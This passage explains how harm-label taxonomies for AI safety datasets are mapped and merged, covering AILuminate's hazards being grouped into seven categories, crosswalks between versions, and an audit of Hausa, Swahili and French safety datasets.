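If a revision merges categories, evaluators can convert old labels to the new categories but can't convert new labels back. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues grouped AILuminate's twelve hazards into seven categories, because some hazards had too few training examples or because they could be recognized by similar signs. For instance, they combined violent crimes with weapons, hate with defamation, and privacy with intellectual property. A text originally labeled as a privacy hazard belongs in the combined category, but a label for the combined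 category doesn't show whether the text revealed a home address or copied a book.

They describe the mapping from seven categories back to twelve as "lossy but consistent", meaning that each category expands to all the hazards it contains. This doesn't quite hold for two of the seven, because they widened the advice category beyond AILuminate's definition and added confidential company information to the privacy category. A leaked business plan would therefore be mapped to AILuminate's privacy and intellectual property hazards even if it fitted neither definition. The crosswalk should mark both categories as broader than the hazards they came from.

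Joining two crosswalks can link categories that don't match. Suppose version 1 has a category for hidden text in emails, version 2 has one for all indirect prompt injections, and version 3 has one for hidden text in documents. The version 1 and version 3 categories are both linked to the version 2 category, so software that follows the links might transfer email cases to the document category. Mapping version 1 directly to version 3 avoids this mistake.

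Mapping between unrelated taxonomies takes even more judgement. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets that contain Hausa, Swahili or French. The datasets used at least ten different schemes for labelling harm, none equivalent to another. Some schemes only marked text as offensive or not, while others had a dozen hazards or scored toxicity in eight ways. To compare the datasets, the researchers used three rules to map the labels to six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation.

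Their first rule is to map a label by its definition rather than its name. One dataset has a "dangerous speech" label, which could mean almost anything, but the dataset defines it as incitement to communal or political violence, so it belongs under extremism. If a label covers two of the six categories, they record it under both and flag it, as with a Hausa dataset's "offensive" label, which mixes hate speech with harassment. A label that fits none of the six stays outside the framework. This rule excluded a set of Swahili tests for fraud and data leaks by agents. Including them would have made the coverage of harmful content look better than it was.

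Recording a label under two categories works for an audit of which harms the datasets cover, but not for a count of failures. Onuoha and colleagues also avoid counting relabeled material twice. One Swahili dataset has 101,014 items, but its makers built it from three collections already in the audit. Counting its items as new would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data.

A single annotator assessed each language within each dataset, so another team might have assigned some categories differently. The researchers therefore kept every dataset's original labels beside their own six categories, which lets anyone who disagrees with a mapping redo it.
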